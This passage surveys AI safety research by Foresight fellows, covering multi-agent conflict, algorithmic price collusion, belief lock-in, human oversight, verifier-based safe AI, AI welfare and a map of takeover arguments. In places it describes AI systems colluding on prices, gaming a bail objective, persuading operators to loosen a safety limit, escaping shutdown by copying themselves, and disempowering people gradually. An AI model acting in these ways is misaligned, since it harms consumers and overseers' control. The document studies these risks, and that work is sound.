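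They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may do more harm. Their evidence on conflict includes GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. GovSim dates from 2024 and newer models may well do better, but the incentive to take too much would remain.

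The evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with some competition, and by 28% where there were just two competitors. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude. This is an inference from prices, since nobody found an agreement, and the software was much simpler than today's AI agents. Still, the higher margins suggest that firms' software can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to.

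The report also describes seven conditions that make failures more likely. Agents may have private information, like a used-car seller who can't convince a buyer that a good car is good. Errors may spread through a network. Competition may favour aggressive agents. Systems that react to each other may enter feedback loops, as when two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011. Agents may be unable to make credible promises. A group may develop abilities or goals that no member has. A large group also gives attackers more ways in. Several of these conditions can combine. For example, private information may start a conflict, which a feedback loop then worsens and a lack of trust prolongs.

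Believable promises would solve Ana and Ben's problem. Zoe's offer safety does something similar for trades. An equivalent rule here would remove the (5, 0) and (0, 5) outcomes, so the agents could choose only between (3, 3) and (1, 1).

Hammond and colleagues also discuss a solution for agents that are copies of the same model. Each might reason that the other will make the same choice, and therefore cooperate. Some decision theorists accept this argument, but others object that Ana's agent can't affect what Ben's does, so Ana still gets more if hers defects, whatever Ben's agent chooses.

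Later discussion has partly concerned whether multi-agent risk is a separate kind of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists it as its own category. One expert suspected that it could be a key way for people to lose control, as millions of agents produce behaviour nobody intended. Another comment described multi-agent systems as mostly a catalyst for other risks. That view is reasonable for cyberattacks, which agents could make faster or larger. It fits the prisoner's dilemma less well, because neither agent has a fault to amplify. Testing each agent alone would find nothing wrong, which is a good reason to test them together, as Hammond and colleagues recommend.

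### Qiu and the lock-in hypothesis

Language models learn from what people write and then influence what people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make people's beliefs less varied and eventually entrench false ones. Qiu, He and colleagues thank the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation for financial support, so Foresight's connection to this paper is easier to trace than its connection to most fellows' work.

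Their mathematical model has one AI system and many users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user takes repeated measurements that contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each user combines with their own measurements. Users treat the result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs. They therefore count those beliefs twice and pass the inflated version back to the AI, which broadcasts it again.

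Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives to each user's confidence, and *b* the weight each user gives to the AI's. The AI takes in *a* times the combined confidence of all *n* users, and each user then takes in *b* times that total. Every two rounds, existing confidence comes back multiplied by *n* × *a* × *b*.

If that product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's beliefs approach the truth as new measurements come in. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so chance errors in the early measurements become permanent. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when *a* and *b* are both only 0.1. In simulations, beliefs approached the true value when the product was 0.9 but settled on a false one in every run when it was 1.1.

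Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how the AI combines opinions. If it averages them, each user has a weight of 1/*n* and the product is *b*, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. They note that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in. The theorem also counts any belief that isn't exactly right as false, so a hundred people who pool their early measurements might lock in an error too small to matter.

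The team then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as population decline and Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had access to all their opinions. After 200 rounds on the Ginsburg question, opinions that had started in two camps were clustered around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme.

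Some convergence is unsurprising when agents receive no new evidence and are told to trust a shared adviser. The move to an extreme is more interesting, since simple averaging would have left the group in the middle. But one model generated every opinion, and its own bias could have caused that move.

### What the chat records show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas grouped under general ones. Their main test used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

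To measure diversity, they found the smallest branch of the tree containing both concepts in a pair. Two ideas about baptism might share a small branch, while baptism and tax policy would share only a very large one. The measure is logarithmic, so if every pair in a tree of a million concepts shared a branch of a thousand concepts, diversity would be 0.5. Unrelated concepts would score 1 and identical ones 0.

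Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Both trends were statistically significant.

The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. The trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches for which the team had data. The team also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for factors such as language and time. All six versions of that analysis gave a negative effect, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed (*p* = 0.07).

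Even if the new versions did cause the drops, the feedback loop might not be responsible. A new version can differ in its style, its abilities or what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask it. For the loop to be responsible, the model must have learned users' views and returned them in a form that narrowed later views. Messages to a chatbot are also an imperfect record of belief, since someone asking about religion may be doing homework. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. They suggest a randomised experiment using a browser extension that alters chatbot replies for some people, which would be a much better test.

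Qiu's earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), was about what to do if today's moral mistakes get built into AI. It is a set of tools and tests based on nine centuries of text and 18 language models representing different historical periods. It includes three challenges: keeping up with changing values, predicting how they will change next, and managing the loop in which people and AI systems change each other's values, which is another form of the lock-in problem.

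Historical data can show how values changed, but not which changes were improvements. An algorithm that accurately predicts the next century's morals could be predicting a decline. The surviving text also overrepresents people who could write and whose writing others chose to keep. *ProgressGym* can therefore more easily test whether a method follows moral change than whether it follows moral progress.

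### Leech and the yearly survey

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin founded Arb Research in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Arb* page. The consultancy does forecasting, evidence reviews and research on AI and pandemic preparedness. Leech's *academic cv* lists papers on masks and failed replications, a 2026 paper then in review, "LLMs generalise shallowly", and an annual review of AI safety since 2023.

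The third edition, published by Arb Research, covers the year to 30 November 2025. It organises the field into about 70 "research agendas", meaning groups of papers and people with similar methods or aims. The biggest division is between "black-box" work, which studies or changes a model's behaviour, and "white-box" work, which looks inside the model. Other sections cover theory, evaluations and systems with many agents. A typical entry explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer and names some of the people doing it. Some entries also link to critics.

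The entry on data filtering describes removing harmful material before training so that a model never learns it. The hope is that this will be harder to undo than safety training added later. The entry classes the work as engineering and links it to the general problems of specifying human values and of learned goals going wrong in new situations.

This edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Most of the latest increase must come from better searching. The review's *Methodology* page estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into only 360.

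The classification is useful for spotting gaps. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website for the same edition, matches agendas to 13 problems that one school of alignment researchers considers central. It links 29 agendas to the problem of goals going wrong in new situations, 24 to the problem of specifying values, and none to the worry that a plan good enough to prevent disaster may be too complicated for people to check. The six agendas in the new section "Multi-agent first" list 62 outputs in total, only slightly more than the 57 under a single entry for attacking current models to see what they do. This is some evidence for Hammond's view that researchers neglect multi-agent problems.

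But the number of agendas or papers is a poor measure of effort. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", the ordinary process of adjusting models' outputs, yet lists only 18 outputs for it. Much of that work happens inside companies and never becomes a paper. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to write up. Their links between agendas and problems are best guesses about what would happen if the work succeeded.

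They call the review "shallow" because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. That is enough time to learn who is doing what, but not to check a proof or repeat an experiment. The review also excludes policy, misuse and security, so it would miss most of the work on capabilities and credentials by other fellows in the Foresight track.

A reader who commented on *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* reported errors in how it listed their own group's work at the company AE Studio. They said that the three listed papers had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique didn't exist. The reviewers wrote the text themselves but used language models to collect and sort links and to extract details from them. They also asked 10 friends to read the draft and 50 researchers to look over the parts they knew best. The safest way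 to use the review is to follow its links and read the papers directly.

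## Fellows who lead organisations and public work on AI

David Manheim works mostly on policy, which Leech's survey leaves out. He runs a research and advocacy group in Israel and helps write international standards for AI. Nell Watson has also worked on standards. Nora Ammann and Rosie Campbell have led non-profits. Joshua Tan studies how online communities govern themselves, and Jamie Joyce maps public debates.

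### Manheim and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience

According to Foresight Institute's *David Manheim* page, Manheim was one of the original "superforecasters" in the Good Judgement Project, which won a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, before he worked on AI policy. He began setting up the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) in 2021, before Foresight introduced him as a fellow at its 2022 launch event. In *ALTER Israel*, Manheim (2022) announced ALTER's launch that June and said it would build an academic and policy community in Israel around preventing catastrophes. Foresight has also listed him as a mentor, and he advises its grants programme.

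ALTER's early funding came from a few philanthropic funds. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* page lists $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants, more than $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, and $320,000 from the Future Fund, most of which ALTER returned. Excluding the Future Fund grant, the total is about $890,000. More than a third of that was for mathematical alignment research led by Vanessa Kosoy, which now operates largely separately from ALTER.

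*Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Winter, Hollman and Manheim, is about AI systems that act as judges. It draws on two problems from AI safety research, specification (telling a system what its users want) and assurance (checking that it keeps doing that in practice).

Bail decisions show why an AI needs both a well-chosen goal and assurance. If a court trains an AI to match past rulings, it will copy past judges' mistakes. If the court instead trains it to minimise crimes committed on bail, it can score perfectly by releasing nobody. Even with a well-chosen goal, the AI might work well in tests and then badly on a new kind of case. For assurance, the court could keep records of the AI's decisions, have people review a sample and suspend the AI if errors rise.

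Winter and colleagues ask how to make the AI follow the values a court chooses, leaving aside which values those should be. This makes their framework usable in countries with different laws. It also avoids much of what makes judging hard, since judges often disagree about how to weigh fairness to a defendant against public safety.

### When human oversight is real

Manheim has more recently studied what it takes for a person to supervise an AI system. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control prevents failures by limiting the system or intervening while it runs. Oversight covers governance and review after the fact, which can detect failures and make later ones less likely.

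Suppose a bank's AI recommends whether to grant loans, and an employee has to confirm 600 recommendations in a 7.5-hour working day, which leaves 45 seconds for each. If the employee sees only a score and a recommendation, they have little basis for disagreeing and will probably approve almost everything. The bank can say it has a "human in the loop", but the employee has very little control.

A bank manager who reviews an AI's decisions each month might notice that it is rejecting too many applicants from one district, and have it corrected. This oversight is useful because the bank can reconsider the applications. A monthly review would be far less useful for an AI that could shut down a power station in a few seconds. Whether supervision is good enough depends on how quickly the harm occurs and whether anyone can undo it.

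In *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, Manheim hopes that better rules will make it harder for companies to claim oversight that isn't happening or isn't possible. But a strict rule could also do harm. For example, nobody can personally check each card payment that a fraud detector blocks, and banning such detectors would leave customers worse off. A system may therefore be worth using even if people can't control it in real time.

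The distinction could influence ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight of AI that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting. At the end of 2025 member countries were voting on the draft, and ALTER (2025) wanted changes to the wording to make the requirements clearer. By mid-2026 the standard had reached its final draft stage, according to ALTER (2026). It won't be binding, but ALTER argues that governments, companies and courts rely on such documents when they assess whether an organisation met expected practice.

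Manheim has contributed to two other ISO/IEC documents. In one, on the risks of generative AI, ALTER pushed for explicit mention of bioterrorism and loss of control. In the other, on reliability, it wanted clear statements of what testing can't establish. ALTER also lent much of his time to Evals-Consensus.AI, a project to find out what AI testing specialists agree on. It used a Delphi process, in which experts typically answer questions separately, see how the group answered and then revise their views. The process is complete, and the team was writing up the results in mid-2026. Their agreement would help a regulator choose a test, but it wouldn't prove that the test predicts how an AI behaves in use.

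As evidence of its influence, ALTER also reports that language models gave a 40% probability that an institutional proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew directly or indirectly on ALTER's 2025 work on audit standards boards. A language model can compare the two texts, but the comparison can't show what Hassabis or his advisers read, and similar ideas may have reached them from elsewhere. The committee work is better evidence, although many people contribute to a standard and it is hard to tell whose words changed the result.

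ALTER has tentative funding until the end of 2028, subject to final agreement on new grants. It has worked on a broad range of issues for its size, including AI standards, biosecurity and getting Israel to require iodine in table salt.

### Watson and telling people from machines

Nell Watson was a fellow in 2017, for machine ethics, and later worked on standards. Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) says she had recently founded a working group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes standards. The group's subject was confusion about whether someone is dealing with a human or an AI. The report also credits her with a paper on simulated treatments for covid.

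A standard could tell companies how to label an AI, but many conversations involve both a person and an AI. A customer-service worker might send a reply that an AI drafted after reading it carefully, skimming it or not reading it. A label that offers only "human" or "AI" would not distinguish these cases. A customer disputing a bill may care less about who wrote the message than about whether a person considered the complaint and can change the decision.

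Labels also depend on honesty, because a fraudster would claim to be human even if reputable companies followed the standard. The cryptography that El Damaty works on could help a little, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that someone holds a credential issued only to people. But that person could still paste in text from a chatbot.

### Ammann and research across disciplines

*Foresight's May Newsletter* (2024) calls Nora Ammann a 2024 fellow but doesn't name her track. She was probably in the AI track, because she gave her talk on resilience to Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation seminar group.

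By 2024 Ammann had co-founded and led PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems). It brings researchers from other subjects into AI safety, on the theory that natural and artificial intelligence have useful parallels. For example, a biologist who studies how ants divide up work might have methods that apply to groups of AI agents. The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2021 grant report lists $305,000 for the PIBBSS summer fellowship, more than two years before Ammann's fellowship at Foresight.

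The programme is mainly for people who have a doctorate or are close to finishing one. It ran in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its alumni have gone into universities, AI safety laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to PIBBSS. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 round quotes a mentor who described one output as "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. That would be a good result for someone new to the field. But one mentor's opinion of one paper is a small sample, and some participants would have moved into AI safety anyway. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's effect.

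PIBBSS has since become Principles of Intelligence, and Ammann no longer leads it. In 2026, AI Safety South Africa used the PIBBSS approach to run a research fellowship in Cape Town, with Principles of Intelligence as a partner, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026).

### Proving that an action is safe

Ammann moved to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, as a technical specialist. According to Foresight Institute's *Building resilience for the age of intelligence*, she helps manage ARIA's Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that builds prototypes of provable guarantees for safety-critical uses of AI. The programme's approach is close to Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that Ammann worked on and Foresight Institute announced in its 2024 newsletter.

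The framework has three parts. A world model describes what could happen after each action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether an action meets the specification, either with certainty or with a limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI controls the pumps for a reservoir that overflows at 100 centimetres. The water is at 90 centimetres and, according to the world model, rain can add at most 2 centimetres in the next hour. The AI proposes pumping in another 5. The verifier calculates a maximum of 90 + 5 + 2 = 97 centimetres and approves the action. If the AI proposed pumping in 9, the level could reach 101, so the verifier would reject the action.

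The verifier can check an action without information about why the AI chose it. Even if the AI were confused or hostile, any action that passed would be safe according to the world model. Zoe, the smart-contract framework that Kate Sills worked on, protects traders from dishonest contracts in a similar way.

But a proof about the model may not hold for the real reservoir. If a storm adds 12 centimetres, the approved action takes the water to 107 and the reservoir overflows. The proof contains no error, because the model ruled out such a storm. The main objection to the approach is that, for powerful AI acting in the world at large, building a good enough model may be as hard as making the AI safe.

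Using probabilities helps, as long as they cover the whole period of use. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of more than 2 centimetres of rain in any given hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the hours are independent, the chance of at least one such hour in a year is about 58%. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 could also be wrong, and the verifier can't discover that from the model alone.

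The specification is also harder to write when people are involved. Engineers can define an overflow precisely, but they can't define "harm" nearly as well. An AI that advises the reservoir's operators might persuade them to raise the limit, which a model containing only water and pumps wouldn't represent.

A reasonable reply is to start where the models are good and the goals are clear. MATS's *Nora Ammann (ARIA)* page describes her work as including verified software, microelectronics and physical control systems, which engineers understand far better than they understand societies. Engineers could also monitor the reservoir and switch to a simple backup controller when the rain exceeds the model's assumptions, provided they notice in time. The approach looks promising for such systems, but much less so for an AI with a broad instruction to run a company or advise a government.

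Ammann has also studied a danger that this kind of proof could easily miss. She co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could slowly lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of them. Each decision to hand over a task might be safe on its own, so a verifier that checked the decisions separately could approve them all, even if people would have rejected the combined result.

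### Campbell and the welfare of AI systems

Rosie Campbell was already at OpenAI when she became a fellow. Foresight Institute's *2022 Fellow Rosie Campbell* page describes her as leading a team of safety specialists working on the responsible use of language models. She had previously been a research engineer at the BBC, assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and head of safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, where she worked on how researchers should publish advances that others might misuse. She later led OpenAI's Policy Frontiers team, according to Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell* profile.

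Campbell moved into AI welfare after the fellowship. Foresight Institute's *Rosie Campbell* page lists her current post as managing director of Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

Asking an AI system isn't a reliable way to find out whether it has feelings. A language model learns from text in which people describe pain, boredom and fear, so it can produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Its developer can also train it to deny having feelings, which would make the denial just as hard to interpret. Researchers can look for other evidence, such as whether a model's internal workings resemble processes that scientists associate with consciousness in animals. But scientists disagree about which processes matter.

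If AI systems can suffer and people ignore it, the harm could be enormous, because a company can run millions of copies of a single system. If they can't suffer and people protect them anyway, the protections could waste money or make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Some precautions, such as keeping a retired model's files instead of deleting them, cost little enough to be worth taking despite the uncertainty. Others, such as refusing to test a model under stress, could conflict directly with safety work.

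Eleos plans to build relationships with leading AI companies and work out how to influence them, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* page. Campbell's years at OpenAI should help. But a small non-profit needs the companies' cooperation to study their most advanced models, and this dependence could make it reluctant to criticise them.

### Tan and changes of government online

Joshua Tan's Metagovernance Project studies how online communities make and change their rules. It won a million-dollar grant from the US National Science Foundation to study "governance transitions" with the University of California, Davis, the University of Washington and the University of Colorado Boulder. Foresight Institute listed the grant among its fellows' achievements for 2022.

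One such transition would be a founder handing control of a forum to an elected council. The members might approve new rules that let the council decide whom to ban, but the founder can ignore the council while holding the only administrator account. The transition isn't complete until the software gives the council the powers it has under the rules. Lemmer-Webber's capability systems could make such a handover easier, because the founder could let the council ban people without also letting it read their private messages.

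It is hard to tell whether a new form of government makes a community better. Communities often change their rules during a crisis, when members are already leaving. If a forum recovers after adopting a council, the council may have caused the recovery, or the crisis may have passed on its own. Researchers could compare the forum with similar ones that had a crisis but kept their old rules, although no two communities are alike.

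### Joyce and the map of AI risk debates

In 2023 Jamie Joyce's organisation, the Society Library, began mapping the debates about AI alignment, safety and existential risk. Foresight Institute reported that the project had an offer of a $150,000 matching grant, and that Joyce hosted "AI Knowledge Mapping" hackathons every Tuesday that summer at the Internet Archive in San Francisco.

The map was to be a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements. To build one for a debate, an editor splits each argument into claims that people can dispute separately. The argument that AI will take power from humanity might become four claims:

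1. Developers will build AI that outperforms people at most tasks.
2. At least one such system will have goals that its developers didn't intend.
3. Those goals will lead it to try to take power.
4. People will be unable to stop it.

The editor then links each objection to the claim it challenges. "Developers will find bad goals during testing" goes under the second claim, and "we could switch it off" goes under the fourth. A reply that the AI might copy itself to other computers would go under the switch-off objection. Evidence can go under any claim or reply.

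This arrangement helps people find out where they disagree. Suppose one reader gives the first claim a probability of 80% and each of the other three 50%, assuming in each case that the earlier claims are true. The conclusion has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. A second reader agrees about the first three claims but gives the fourth only 10%, which makes the conclusion 2% likely. They can then discuss whether people could stop a hostile system instead of arguing about AI in general.

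The numbers need care. An editor can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into more steps, because readers tend to give each step a moderate probability and forget to assume that the earlier ones are true. There may be other routes to the same conclusion. For example, a dictator could use an obedient AI to take power, so refuting the second claim wouldn't remove every danger. A good map has to show these alternatives as well as the objections to each step.

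In two progress updates from 2023, Foresight reported the start of the project and the hackathons, but not a finished map. Any map from that year would now need a lot of revision, because AI systems have since done many things people then expected to remain out of reach. Its structure would go out of date more slowly, since new evidence about what AI can do might change the first claim without affecting the argument about whether people could stop it.
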